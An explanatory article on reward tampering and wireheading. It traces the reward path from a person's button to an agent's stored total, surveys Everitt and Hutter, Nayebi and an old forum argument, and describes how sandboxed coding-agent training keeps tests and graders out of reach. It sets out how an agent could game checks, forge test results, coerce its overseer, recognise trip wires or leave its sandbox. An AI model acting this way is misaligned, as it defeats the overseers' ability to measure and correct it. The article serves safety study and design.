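# Securing a reward system against an AI that can modify its own reward hardware

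## What a reward system is and what it means to short-circuit one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns or plans using numbers that reflect how well it is doing. The program, called an agent, acts in its environment one step at a time. At each step it takes an action (such as a motor movement or a keystroke) and receives an observation (such as a camera image) and a number called the reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set the problem up this way in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda written mostly at the AI company DeepMind. The agent's objective is to pick actions that maximize either the average reward or a weighted sum of rewards over time.

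In the simplest reward system, a person watches a robot clean an office and presses a button when satisfied. A wire carries the signal to the robot, which records a press as 1 and no press as 0. The person cares whether the office is clean, but the robot's software handles only the number. The system can fail at any step that turns the state of the office into that number.

As Leike and colleagues point out, an agent may need weeks of play to learn a single Atari video game, and nobody can sit beside it that long judging each move. They propose instead a reward model, a second program that learns from human feedback what the user intends and then issues the rewards. This program does the same job as the button, so the picture of the person, the button and the wire still applies.

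### Return and discounting

An agent that looked only at its next reward would be useless for work that pays off late. Designers therefore have it maximize the return, which is the total of all rewards, usually with later ones counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay.

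Suppose the cleaning robot has two options. It can wipe the desks straight away, which earns a press at each of steps 0 and 1 and then nothing. Or it can move the furniture and clean properly, which earns nothing at first and then a press at each of steps 2, 3 and 4. With γ = 0.9, the quick job has a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the thorough job has a higher return of 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 2.2. With γ = 0.5 in the same office, the quick job has a much higher return than the thorough one, 1.5 compared with about 0.44.

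Discounting also makes an endless stream of rewards add up to a finite total. With γ = 0.9, a press at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to this robot, the same as ten undiscounted presses.

### Planners and trained policies

Reward can shape a machine's behaviour in two quite different ways, and people discussing tampering often switch between them without saying so.

A planner uses a model of the world to predict what future states its possible actions may lead to, then picks the plan it scores highest. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early catalogue of the ways machine-learning systems could cause accidents, describes agents of this kind. A planner can come up with a plan that neither it nor anyone else has ever tried. If its model covers the wire and predicts that bridging two contacts will produce a steady run of 1s, the planner will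 score bridging them as it would any other plan.

A trained policy works differently. A policy, as Leike and colleagues define it, is a mapping from everything the agent has done and observed so far to a probability for each possible next action. Training adjusts that mapping. Roughly, when a press arrives, the training rule makes the actions that preceded it more likely in future. The rule is bookkeeping and has no foresight. What comes out at the end need not contain any representation of reward at all: the engineers could cut the wire once training is over and the robot would go on cleaning. Past rewards explain how its habits came about, which is a different thing from saying that it now aims at reward. And if the robot never touched the wire during training, no press ever strengthened wire-touching. (If it did brush against the wire by accident, and a burst of reward followed, training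 would strengthen exactly that.)

Real systems can mix the two, because a planner may rely on learned parts and a trained policy may have learned to plan. So it is safer to ask how a particular behaviour arises than to classify a whole system as one or the other.

### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

Reward hacking, the broadest of the three terms, means getting high reward in any way without doing what the designer intended. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that is rewarded for cleaning up messes and makes new messes so that it can clean them. In this case the button and the wire work perfectly, but the designers rewarded the wrong thing.

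Leike and colleagues call this variety reward gaming, and they reproduce an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues that demonstrates it. The experimenters took a fully trained reward model for an Atari game, froze it so that no further human feedback could correct it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's reward from the model kept rising while its actual score in the game fell sharply.

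Reward tampering is a form of reward hacking in which an agent interferes with the process that computes or delivers its reward. Leike and colleagues give the example of the video game Super Mario World, in which a player can execute arbitrary code from inside the game. An agent could in theory use this to write itself a higher score. They conceded in 2018 that the existing examples were somewhat contrived.

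A much older case arose on its own in Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by altering its own rules of thumb. Yampolskiy retells it in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, a survey of tampering and proposed remedies. Eurisko tracked how often each rule contributed to a good result. Eventually a rule arose whose only action was to search for highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. Its rating became very high, since it appeared to be partly responsible for anything good that happened in the system. This didn't require foresight, because once a rule with a forged record had arisen, the rating system favoured it.

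The distinction between gaming and tampering matters because they need different fixes. A designer can in principle counter gaming by improving the reward function, the rule that sets how much reward each outcome earns. But a better reward function doesn't stop an agent that can overwrite the memory where the result is stored. Leike and colleagues write that tampering may call for better protecting the integrity of the reward model's software and hardware, and of the feedback that trains it.

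The line between gaming and tampering is not perfectly sharp. Amodei and colleagues also imagine a robot that is rewarded for seeing no messes and closes its eyes. This looks like gaming, since the designers should never have rewarded it for not seeing messes. But Leike and colleagues count interference with the observations behind the reward as tampering, and closing one's eyes is a fairly clear case of that.

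Wireheading, the narrowest term, is tampering in which the agent triggers its own reward directly, as when the robot bridges the contacts of the button wire. The word goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which a rat could press a lever to send current through an electrode implanted in a reward area of its brain. According to Yampolskiy, the rats pressed the lever without rest and would even cross an electrified grid to reach it.

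Writers use the word "wireheading" loosely. Amodei and colleagues apply it to any agent that tampers with the physical implementation of its reward, and Yampolskiy extends it even to counterfeit money. He also notes a limit to the comparison with rats, which is that nobody knows how to make a computer feel pleasure in the human sense. The two cases are still similar in how the reward is wired, because a signal that normally follows from some achievement has a separate input that something can activate directly.

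### The claim that no reward system can be made safe from a superintelligence

A September 2013 post on LessWrong, an online forum, argued that an AI could understand what its makers had meant and still not act on it. In the comments, one participant suggested that an AI that seized its own reward button would be fairly harmless. It would need the button, a large battery and a place where nothing would disturb it, so it could go to intergalactic space and keep pressing the button until after the stars had gone out.

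Another commenter argued that the AI would not need the button. It could get the same effect by soldering the wires together, acting at or inside the chip, or setting the memory cells that record the result. At a lower level still, some mechanism must combine rewards with some kind of clock. An AI with a good enough model of its own hardware could therefore get the equivalent of "sitting forever in space being rewarded, within one instant", and waiting any longer would add nothing. The commenter concluded that it would be very hard in practice to "superintelligence-proof" a reward system (a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human) so that no such instant solution remains, given that the AI will modify the hardware its reward runs on.

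This was a remark in a forum thread, which the commenter introduced with "my understanding is" and did not support with a derivation or an experiment. The other side partly conceded, agreeing that it is very hard to *guarantee* that a system will prefer longer stretches of reward, whether or not it can alter its hardware. The commenter replied that, even without requiring a guarantee, it is hard to build an AI that would be unable to find something better than waiting. The commenter compared the difference to that between a true conjecture and a proof, but said it was larger. This difference matters to a designer because a reward system might be secure even if no one can show that it is.

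The claim also goes further than the usual worry about tampering. Amodei and colleagues write that an agent which has found an easy way to high reward "won't be inclined to stop", which describes a machine that keeps a stream of rewards coming. This supports the concern that an agent might seize the reward signal, but they do not discuss in that passage whether one edit to the hardware could replace the whole stream.

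### What a designer would have to show

Suppose someone has to build the office robot and wants it to be safe against all this. Three questions decide the matter:

- Can the agent reach the reward path, meaning any component between the person's judgment and the number that the agent maximizes or that its training uses?
- Would tampering score higher than doing the task?
- Would this particular agent act on that?

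Tampering needs a yes to all three. One well-founded no would be enough.

It is hard to rule out that an agent can reach the path that produces its reward. Amodei and colleagues observe that however abstract a reward may be, something has to compute it, "such as a sensor or a set of transistors", and an agent that can act broadly enough in the world could in principle tamper with those. When a human is in the reward loop, that person is part of the path too, which they find particularly worrying because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. To rule out tampering, the designer would have to show that no sequence of actions open to the agent changes any part of the path, and a single overlooked route would invalidate the argument. This gets harder as the agent improves, since on their account the probability of a workable hack rises with the complexity of the agent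 and of the strategies available to it. The 2013 commenter assumed an AI that can alter its reward hardware and described what follows, so the remark gives no independent reason to think that every AI will be able to do so.

Whether tampering scores higher than honest work is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose honest cleaning earns the robot a press at every second step on average. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is 5. Suppose also that bridging the wire takes three steps, during which the robot earns nothing, and yields a 1 at every step from then on. The return is then 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29. Tampering therefore has the higher expected return unless the person catches the robot in time, and cuts its reward to zero for good, in more than about 31 percent of cases. To rule out an incentive to tamper, a designer has to show that the best return from any tampering within the robot's reach is no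 greater than the best return from honest work. The 2013 claim matters most here, because if a change to the hardware counted at once as the greatest possible return, no honest work could have a higher one.

Whether the agent would act on the difference depends on the kind of agent. For a planner that scores its plans by the reward signal it expects to receive, the answer follows almost automatically from the other two answers, provided that its model of the world is accurate. If the model leaves out the wire, the robot will leave the wire alone, but only until the model improves. A higher score does not by itself cause a trained policy to do anything, and researchers disagree about whether such systems come to seek reward at all. Concluding that an agent would not act on the difference therefore requires evidence about that particular agent, and the evidence has to hold up as the agent becomes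 more capable.

That kind of evidence is hard to collect. Amodei and colleagues suggest trip wires, which are weaknesses that the designers plant and the agent could exploit but shouldn't, with monitoring that stops the agent as soon as it does. They add that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire and avoid it while still taking less obvious harmful actions. A clean record on such a test therefore wouldn't show whether a robot always leaves its reward hardware alone or had recognized the test.

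## Tracing the path from the button to the number the agent maximizes

Whether an agent can reach its reward path depends on what the path contains. In the office robot, the path begins when the person makes a judgment and presses the button. The wire then carries a voltage to an input pin on the robot's chip. At each clock tick, which marks one step, the chip reads the pin and writes a 1 or a 0 into a memory cell. The reward function's code turns that bit into a reward. An accumulator then discounts the reward and adds it to a running total. If the robot also learns, a training rule uses the rewards to adjust the stored numbers (learned values or weights) that govern its later choices.

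An agent that maximizes reward could interfere at any of these points. Everitt and Hutter (2018) made a similar inventory for several designs in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, asking whether the agent's actions could alter each component. In general, the further along the path an agent interferes, the fewer components it still depends on.

### From the person's judgment to the input pin

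An agent can get real button presses without doing the work by changing the person's judgment. Everitt and Hutter imagine a household robot whose owner rewards it with a remote control. The remote works only with the owner's fingerprint, and the signal travels through an encrypted channel. The robot gets around these protections by taking the owner's vinyl records hostage and threatening to break one whenever the reward is less than the maximum. The state of the house no longer affects its reward. But the robot still needs a working remote, channel and receiver, and an owner who can press the button and is frightened enough to do so.

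An agent can also change what the person sees without changing the person's judgment. Everitt and Hutter cite a real case in which a robot that should have grasped an object instead placed its hand so that it looked to a human observer as if it were holding the object.

If the agent presses the button itself, the person's opinion no longer affects the reward. The person is then only a threat, because they could take the button away. In one example, the button is on the robot's head, and the robot bangs its head against a wall. If the agent bridges the contacts of the wire, the button becomes irrelevant too, and locking it in a safe would not stop the rewards. If the agent holds the input pin at the voltage that means "pressed", the rewards continue even if the person cuts the wire. The agent then depends only on parts inside its own casing, such as the power supply, the clock and the circuit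 that reads the pin.

None of this earns the robot more than a 1 at each step, because the pin has only two states.

### The memory cell and the reward function's code

A memory cell can hold any number its format allows. *AIXIjs* (2017), a JavaScript demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, includes a grid world with one tile that lets an agent modify its own sensors. An agent that steps on it can make every later reward read as the largest whole number JavaScript handles reliably, roughly 10¹⁶, which is far more than ordinary play earns.

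If the office robot could write such a number into its memory cell, it would no longer need the pin or anything earlier in the path. But the chip writes a new value to the cell at every tick, so the robot would have to repeat the edit each time or stop the chip from updating the cell.

Altering the reward function's code avoids this problem. Everitt and Hutter note that corrupting the reward signal affects only the current step, while a change to the reward function may last. One of their hypothetical agents receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, which replaces the reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. The content of the memory cell is then irrelevant, and the agent only has to keep the altered code and whatever comes after it intact.

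### The accumulator, the clock and the learned values

The accumulator in the office robot follows a simple rule at each step:

G ← G + γᵗr

Here G is the running total, t is the step number from the clock, and r is the latest reward. With γ = 0.9, a press at step 20 adds about 0.12 to the total. If the robot held the step counter at 0, the same press would add 1. If it made the clock tick faster, it would collect more rewards per hour. If it wrote a number straight into G, it would no longer need the rewards, the clock, the code or any other earlier component. It would only have to preserve the stored total and whatever reads it.

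Some agents have no such total to overwrite. A planner may forecast the reward at each future step and add up the forecasts as it compares plans, so the addition is part of the planning. If this planner considers rewriting its addition rule tomorrow, it scores that plan with today's rule, so the rewrite doesn't raise the score. The 2013 claim about an instant solution therefore seems to apply only to an agent that maximizes a stored total or the result of its own future arithmetic. This restriction is easy to miss when "the reward" is used for everything from the button to the total.

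Unlike the earlier components, the learned values or weights determine what the agent does. A learned value is an estimate of the return that will follow an action. If the robot set all its estimates to the maximum, nothing earlier on the path would affect them until training resumed. But every action would then look equally good, and the robot would have no basis for choosing one. An agent that tampers this far along the path risks damaging what it needs to act.

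*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) formally models two ways an agent could modify itself. It could change its future policy or its future utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. The paper argues that it would be hard to keep highly intelligent agents from finding ways to modify themselves.

A milder, related problem already occurs in practice. Some systems learn a model of the world and then search for a policy that does well in that model. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the search may find policies that exploit errors in the model, so that the predicted reward is high but the policy doesn't necessarily work in the actual environment. They think this may be more benign than other kinds of tampering, since it usually leaves the agent ineffective.

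### Reward function, feedback and input

The 2019 paper replaced the 2018 report, and its authors revised it in 2021 together with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna. It is the most careful attempt to classify these possibilities. The reward at step t is

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θᴿₜ)

Sₜ is the state of the world at that step. R is the general form of the scoring rule, and Θᴿₜ (theta) stands for its parameters, the settings that fix how much each state earns. For the office robot, the rule might be Θᴿₜ times the number of clean desks. With the parameter at 1, four clean desks earn 4. The robot can raise its reward by cleaning a fifth desk, or by changing the parameter to 100. The small t on Θᴿₜ matters here, because it allows the parameters to change over time, including as a result of the agent's own actions. (The paper's running example, in which an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid, has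 the same structure.)

Everitt and Hutter use a causal influence diagram, a network with arrows from causes to effects, to find where an agent would have a reason to tamper. The agent can influence only what lies downstream of its actions, and it gains only if that influence reaches its reward. Anything on a route from an action to a reward is therefore a possible target for tampering, unless every route from it to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions. In that case, as with the agent's memory of where the desks are, the agent gains only by making the component more informative.

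The 2019 version distinguishes three kinds of reward tampering:

- Reward function tampering changes the process that decides the reward, for instance by changing Θᴿₜ.
- Feedback tampering changes the data from which a reward model learns those parameters. The agent might stop the user from giving feedback while it exploits a flaw in the model, or manipulate the user into approving.
- Input tampering changes what the reward function receives. The reward function usually has access only to an observation, Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ), where Θᴼₜ describes how the observation depends on the state. A picture glued in front of the camera changes that relation.

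A robot also changes what its camera shows whenever it turns its head. The revised version therefore counts a change as input tampering only if the change takes the relation beyond its intended range. It also treats feedback tampering as a form of reward function tampering, which leaves two main kinds of tampering.

These categories describe what a component does in a particular design, so the same piece of hardware can fall under different ones. If the person issues the rewards, the wire carries the output of the reward function. If the person's presses train a reward model, the same wire carries feedback. The components of the office robot then fall into place as follows:

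| Component | Person issues the rewards | Person trains a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | Input | Feedback |
| The person's judgment | Reward function | Feedback |
| Press, wire, pin and memory cell | Reward function (its output) | Feedback |
| Camera that supplies the reward model | Not used | Input |
| Reward function's code | Reward function | Reward function |
| Clock and accumulator | No place | No place |
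| The agent's own values or weights | No place | No place |

The table leaves out the agent's own weights because the formula for Rₜ doesn't contain them. Everitt and Hutter discuss changes to an agent's policy and to its model of the world, but as separate matters.

The models' omission of the clock and the accumulator has more serious consequences for the 2013 claim. In these models, the agent maximizes the sum of its rewards over a fixed series of steps. An action can affect the state, the parameters or the observations, but no arrow runs from an action to the step number or to the addition itself, so the modeled agent cannot alter the clock or the accumulator.

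Everitt and Hutter recognize part of this gap, calling the division into discrete, objective time steps a critical assumption. An agent that could manipulate how those steps are interpreted might get more reward by making more of them pass when reward is high and fewer when it is low. Their 2018 report had also listed objective time as a limitation and warned that subtle errors might arise if the agent's concept of time differed from the designer's. Neither work models an agent that can tamper with time or considers one that overwrites the total.

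Their formal results therefore support the concern about an agent that seizes a stream of rewards. In the 2018 report, each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the agent does best by receiving a 1 at every step forever. Tampering can produce that stream, but no single edit in the model could replace it. This work neither confirms nor refutes the instantaneous solution. To represent that solution, a model would need a node for the stored total and an arrow to it from the agent's actions.

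### Replacing the person with a device

A designer who worries about threats and persuasion might replace the person with a device. The device could inspect the office with its own cameras, compute a utility function from what it finds and send the result to the robot. Threats would not work on it.

But the device is another physical object on the same path. An agent can falsify its inputs, change its code or bridge its output wire. The path from the input pin onwards is unchanged. A planner that maximizes the number it receives would compare ways of influencing the device by their predicted effect on that number, just as it did with ways of influencing the person.

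*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that might model its reward as whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard, or as a simple function of the pixels that some camera records. Under either model, the best plan includes taking over the keyboard or the camera, if that is feasible.

Everitt and Hutter reach a similar result by comparing a preprogrammed reward function with a person who supplies the rewards. With a person, the designer can't misspecify the reward in code, and the agent gains nothing by corrupting its own observations because the person relies on separate ones. But the person can cause comparable problems by misperceiving things, giving in to threats or changing their mind under the influence of drugs. Everitt and Hutter prove that in both designs, if an agent maximizes the rewards it receives, any history with a reward of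 1 at every step is optimal, even if corruption produced those rewards.

The argument still holds if the device is moved inside the robot's casing. A planner has no inclination to protect its internal parts unless its objective gives it one, whereas people usually protect their own bodies. Everitt and Hutter describe a hypothetical program that administers a computer system and has a carefully designed reward function. While monitoring a suspicious process, it finds a variable in memory that correlates almost perfectly with its own reward. Changing that variable raises the reward far beyond its normal range. No person was involved in issuing the rewards, and the program did not need to look beyond the system it was already administering.

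The evaluator can even be the agent itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) considers language models that grade their own work, and argues that preventing wireheading requires architectures in which agents don't control their reward signals and can't gain control of them. Automating the evaluation doesn't by itself meet that condition, but it does allow a designer to let the agent consult a programmed reward function directly, which some remedies depend on. A person's judgment is much harder to make available this way.

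### The same path in a coding agent

Developers now train coding agents with automatic evaluators of this kind. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands, usually inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). In the training method of *SWE-Master* (2026), the agent tries to resolve a reported software issue. It receives a reward of 1 if its changes pass all the relevant unit tests (small programs that check how the code behaves) and 0 otherwise. These tests replace the person's judgment in the office. Some of them fail before the repair and should pass afterwards, while others already pass and should continue to.

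The agent has to be able to write to the repository, the collection of files that makes up the software, because editing it is the task. It may also be able to edit any tests stored there. Developers can therefore keep the decisive tests elsewhere until the agent has finished. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes two arrangements:

- For some tasks, the system puts a checker into the sandbox after the agent exits, runs it and then deletes it. The agent never has access to the checker, but the checker runs in an environment to which the agent has been writing.
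- For repository tasks, the system extracts the agent's changes, applies them to a second, newly created sandbox and runs the tests there. The agent hasn't written to that sandbox before, although its changes are now part of it.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) also evaluates the agent's work in the sandbox where the agent ran. It supplies the grading tools as read-only files and controls the network restrictions through a privileged component that the agent cannot modify. So even within one sandbox, the agent can write to only some parts of the path.

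The test result then has to reach the rest of the system, as the signal did through the wire in the office. If the system read the result from a file the agent could edit, the agent could tamper with this part of the path too. *sudo L7* (2026), which evaluates coding agents on engineering tasks, instead takes the grade from the grader's own output. It copies the grading criteria into the agent's container only after the agent's turn ends. The agent still has a less direct way to influence the grade, because the grader also reads the test output, which can contain text the agent has shaped. The safeguards include tags that separate such text from the grading instructions.

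Further along, the path can leave the agent's machine. In *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026), the sandboxes run on a computing cluster and the training program runs on cloud servers. The trainer collects the record of each attempt through a network tunnel. The agent can write to its workspace in the sandbox, but the weights that training adjusts are on the cloud servers.

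For the last calculation, *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) computes statistics over the rewards of a group of attempts and derives an advantage for each attempt, a number that reflects how well it did relative to the others. The trainer applies this number to every token (a word or piece of a word) the model generated during the attempt, and the training rule adjusts the weights accordingly. Unlike the office robot with its running total, a system that gives one reward for a whole attempt, as in these examples, doesn't need a clock to add up a long stream of rewards. To change the final number without changing the test result, an agent would have to reach the trainer's calculation, which in the cloud arrangement means getting out of the sandbox and into another machine.

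## Calculating the instantaneous solution

An agent that takes over its reward button has to keep the button pressed, whereas an agent that overwrites a stored total might have to act only once. The 2013 forum argument rests on this difference. The argument holds only for some machines, depending on which number they use to score their plans.

### From the held button to the written total

The commenter developed the argument in two LessWrong discussions. It is easiest to follow as a series of improvements to a crude plan.

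In the crude plan, the agent seizes the button and holds it down. Another participant in the second discussion imagined an AI that gets a robotic arm or a foolish janitor to tape the button down, then stops anyone from removing the tape. The commenter replied that an AI that stopped there would be rather stupid, because tape can peel off. Soldering the wires together gives the same signal and has fewer ways to fail.

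Soldered wires still deliver only one reward per clock tick, so the next improvement is a faster clock. In the 2013 thread, the commenter argued that an AI wanting as many rewards as possible during the lifetime of the universe would speed up its clock if it could do so without harm, and the other side agreed. The commenter raised this only to show that real time is not the relevant variable, and didn't expect the AI to pursue a faster clock. Doing so would take more energy, which would seem at first to make the AI more demanding.

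If a machine counts ticks and never measures real time, a billion years of reward is just a large number in a counter and another in a total. An agent that understands how its accumulator works can therefore make one last improvement, which is to skip the additions and write the result. The commenter called waiting for the clock to tick "a dumb solution", and added that reward in software generally isn't pleasure. A person who wants an hour of music has to spend an hour listening, but a program that maximizes the number in a memory cell gains nothing from doing the additions that would normally produce it.

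In the second discussion, the commenter suggested calling this behaviour "wire-clocking". The name refers to tampering with the link between reward and time, which "wireheading" doesn't distinguish from tampering with the reward itself. On the commenter's account, an AI gains nothing by guarding the tape once it has bypassed the button, or by guarding its future self once it has also bypassed the clock. Whether a real agent would stop defending itself is a separate question. The other participant accepted the reasoning and suggested writing it up so others could look for mistakes. The commenter doubted that the idea was new, since it wasn't very difficult.

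Each improvement replaces a cause with its effect: the press with the signal, the signal with the reward, the reward with the total. This helps only if the agent scores its plans by the effect. An agent that valued button presses for their own sake would have no reason to solder anything. The argument therefore applies only up to the quantity the agent uses to score its plans, which the commenter assumed is the total.

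### The arithmetic

As an illustration, suppose the office robot's reward lies between 0 and 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99. The robot's accumulator starts at step 0, adds up the discounted rewards and cannot hold more than 100.

If honest cleaning earns 0.6 a step on average, the return is 0.6/(1 − 0.99) = 60. If the robot holds the button down from the start, it earns 1 at every step, and the return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

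The held button takes time to pay out. After n steps, the total is

G = 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

This passes 50 at step 69 and 99 at step 459, but never reaches 100. At one step per second, 459 steps take 7 minutes and 39 seconds. If the robot makes its clock run a million times faster and the chip reads the button at every tick, the same 459 steps take less than half a millisecond.

The faster clock does not increase the return, because the formula depends on steps, not seconds. It helps only if something outside the machine would otherwise cut the rewards short. Suppose the person unplugs the robot after one minute. At one step per second, the robot has collected about 45, while at a thousand steps per second it has collected practically 100. In the forum version of the argument, the end of the universe cuts the rewards short instead of a person.

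The robot does better still by writing 100 to the accumulator once. Holding the button forever would have produced the same value, and because of the cap, no later reward can add to it.

Writing the total also avoids the discounting. Suppose the robot earns nothing while it is reaching the button. If that takes 50 steps, the held button is worth 0.99⁵⁰ × 100, or about 60.5, barely more than honest work. If it takes 51, the held button is worth slightly less. But the robot could take 5,000 steps to reach the accumulator and the write would still leave 100 there, because the discount factor applies to rewards as they are added to the total, and a direct write bypasses that formula. Making tampering slow can therefore remove the incentive to seize the button, but not the incentive to write the total.

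### Totals without a cap

Without the cap of 100, the write is worth far more, and the maximum depends on how the machine stores numbers. A 32-bit memory cell for whole numbers holds at most 4,294,967,295, which is about 43 million times the return from the held button. The usual 64-bit format for decimal numbers holds values up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸.

The format also determines whether the agent's total can keep growing after the write. In the 64-bit format, the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. Once the total is above roughly 2 × 10¹⁶, adding a reward of 1 leaves it unchanged, because the machine rounds the result back down. In many systems, adding 1 to the largest value in a whole-number cell produces 0, so an agent that wrote that value would also have to stop the accumulator, or the next reward would wipe out its gains.

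Some software lets a whole number take up as much memory as the machine has. Each additional bit then roughly doubles the largest number that fits, so there is no best total to write. The agent could always do better by getting more memory first. Participants in other LessWrong discussions have noticed that this could give an agent a reason to turn all available matter and energy into storage. One of them doubted that the agent could have such a preference, since it cannot represent the larger number and so cannot compare it with the present one. But the same participant suggested that the agent might be able to reason, without writing out the new number, that it would be larger.

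An instantaneous solution requires the reward to have a maximum, which in ordinary hardware may exist only because a programmer chose a convenient number format. Deliberately bounding the reward limits how much the agent can gain by tampering, but it also lets the agent reach the highest possible total with a single write.

### The same plans in three designs

The arithmetic so far shows what the accumulator would contain, but whether an agent would gain by changing it depends on the agent's design. The table gives each plan's score for a machine that scores plans by its stored total, a planner that adds up the rewards it predicts, and a policy whose training is finished.

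| Plan | Machine that scores by stored total | Planner that adds up predicted rewards | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 60 | 60 | No score |
| Hold the button down | 100, approached gradually | 100, spread over all later steps | No score |
| Write 100 into the accumulator, then go back to work | 100, from the first step | 59.4 | No score |

### A machine that scores plans by its stored total

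Suppose a machine predicts, for each plan, what its accumulator will contain when the step counter reaches 10,000, and picks the plan with the highest prediction. Its model of the world has to include its own memory. If the model assumed that the total always equals the sum of past rewards, writing directly to the accumulator would not look like an improvement.

With an accurate model, holding the button and writing the total are worth almost the same, since 10,000 steps of holding the button yield a total only negligibly short of 100. A risk of interruption makes writing the total the better option. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step that somebody permanently stops the robot without erasing its memory, the expected total from holding the button falls to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91, while writing the total in the first step is still worth 100. The commenter similarly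 argued that building huge defences around a reward stream is an imperfect solution, because an asteroid might strike before the defences are finished, or the world might be a simulation that somebody shuts down.

This machine scores the content of the accumulator at step 10,000, so the 100 has to stay there until then. But the step counter is also a number in memory. If the agent can write 100 into the accumulator and 10,000 into the counter, the scoring happens immediately. The commenter's claim that an AI would be indifferent between one second of reward hardware and ten billion years of it requires both edits. If the time of scoring depends on something the agent can't write to, such as a person who reads the total at the end of the month, the agent can set the total to its maximum in one step, but somebody could undo the change before the month ends.

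The instantaneous solution exists for this design, in the strict sense if the agent can write to the clock and in a weaker sense if it can't. But this is an unusual way to build an agent. In much reinforcement learning software, the running total of past rewards is only a record for the engineers, and an agent that overwrote it would only make their graphs inaccurate.

### A planner that adds up predicted rewards

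The more familiar planner scores a plan by

V = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + …

where r̂ₜ (r-hat) is the reward that the planner predicts for step t. In the illustrative numbers, none of these can exceed 1. A plan to write 100 into the accumulator and then go back to work loses one step of cleaning and gains nothing, so it scores 0.99 × 60 = 59.4. The planner prefers honest work to the write, and it prefers the held button to both.

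The planner also never reaches a point where waiting adds nothing. By step 459, a robot that holds the button has collected 99 percent of its return as measured from step 0. But the planner chooses each action by scoring plans from the present step onwards, and from there the held button is worth 100 again. Speeding up the clock makes 459 steps pass in an instant, but the next 459 are then worth as much to the planner as the previous 459 were.

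Real planners cannot forecast infinitely many steps. Many forecast a few and then add a learned estimate of all later rewards, so one number does stand for an endless stream of rewards. If the agent considered the instantaneous solution of overwriting that number, the planner would score the plan with its present estimate, just as it would a change to its addition rule. An accurate estimate gives no credit for a future in which a memory cell holds a wrong number. The plan would look attractive only if the planner were built to predict what its estimator will *output* after the edit and to maximize that output. Such a planner would be scoring plans by a stored number.

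The other side's reply to the commenter in the 2013 thread fits this planner well. According to the reply, a system that values having more rewarded moments would find both a longer time and a faster clock useful, while one that doesn't might have no preference for longer reward. The commenter agreed, and the other side conceded that it is still difficult to guarantee that a system keeps such a preference.

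This is hard because, as the designs above show, "the number of rewarded moments" has to correspond to something inside the machine. If it corresponds to a counter, the agent can write to the counter, and the instantaneous solution is back. The planner avoids this by keeping no count of past moments. It prefers a longer stream because the forecast for that stream has more terms, and it uses the forecast at the moment of choice, before any later edit can take effect. The planner is therefore a counterexample to the idea that every reward maximizer has an instantaneous solution. It is not a guarantee, because the designer would also have to show that the planner will not replace itself with a different kind of machine, and that its model counts steps as the designer intended.

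A planner gets the whole return from one edit when a task gives reward only once, which is common. The coding agents' tasks are like this, so a forged test result gives them the greatest possible return. Seizing a stream of rewards differs from taking the whole return at once only when a task gives reward repeatedly.

### What the rewiring proposition proves

The standard formal result about taking over a reward concerns planners that maximize a stream. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, studies agents that accept correction and shutdown, a property called corrigibility. The paper's first proposition states that an agent which maximizes the discounted sum of a single reward cannot meet all the usual criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments the agent may be unable to observe everything, and it has two special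 actions:

- OFF shuts the agent down, and it receives 0 at every later step.
- REWIRE permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant r̄ (r-bar), which is more than twice as large as any genuine reward.

The proof of the tampering part takes one line. After REWIRE the agent receives r̄ at every step, so its return is

r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99, genuine rewards of at most 1 and a constant of 2.5, rewiring is worth 250. Even a flawless worker who earned 1 at every step could not get more than 100. An agent that maximizes this sum therefore rewires whenever it can. (Any constant above the best genuine reward would do for this step. Nayebi needs the factor of two elsewhere in the proof, to show that the agent can also have a reason to pass through states that people regard as catastrophic.)

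REWIRE differs from the commenter's instantaneous solution because, although it is a single action, its rewards arrive over many steps. One step after rewiring, the agent in this example has received 2.5 out of 250, and it loses the rest if somebody then switches it off. Nayebi remarks that the proof depends only on the rewards that follow the first use of OFF or REWIRE, so it also covers environments where the next event can depend on the entire history. An agent that had already written the greatest possible total would have no later rewards to lose.

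The proposition is good evidence that a planner of this kind has an incentive to seize its reward signal if it has the means. Nayebi, like the commenter, assumes that it does. The proposition does not support the claim that the planner could finish in an instant, and in its model the planner never finishes.

The proposition also assumes that tampering can push the reward well beyond its genuine range. This assumption fails in the office, where holding the button gives a reward of 1 and excellent work could in principle give the same. The robot still gains by holding the button, but only because its actual work gets a reward of 0.6.

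### A trained policy with no total to write

A trained policy doesn't necessarily compare plans by their return. Once training has ended, writing 100 into an accumulator doesn't change the probability of the policy's next action. The write doesn't maximize any quantity, so the instantaneous solution doesn't exist for this design.

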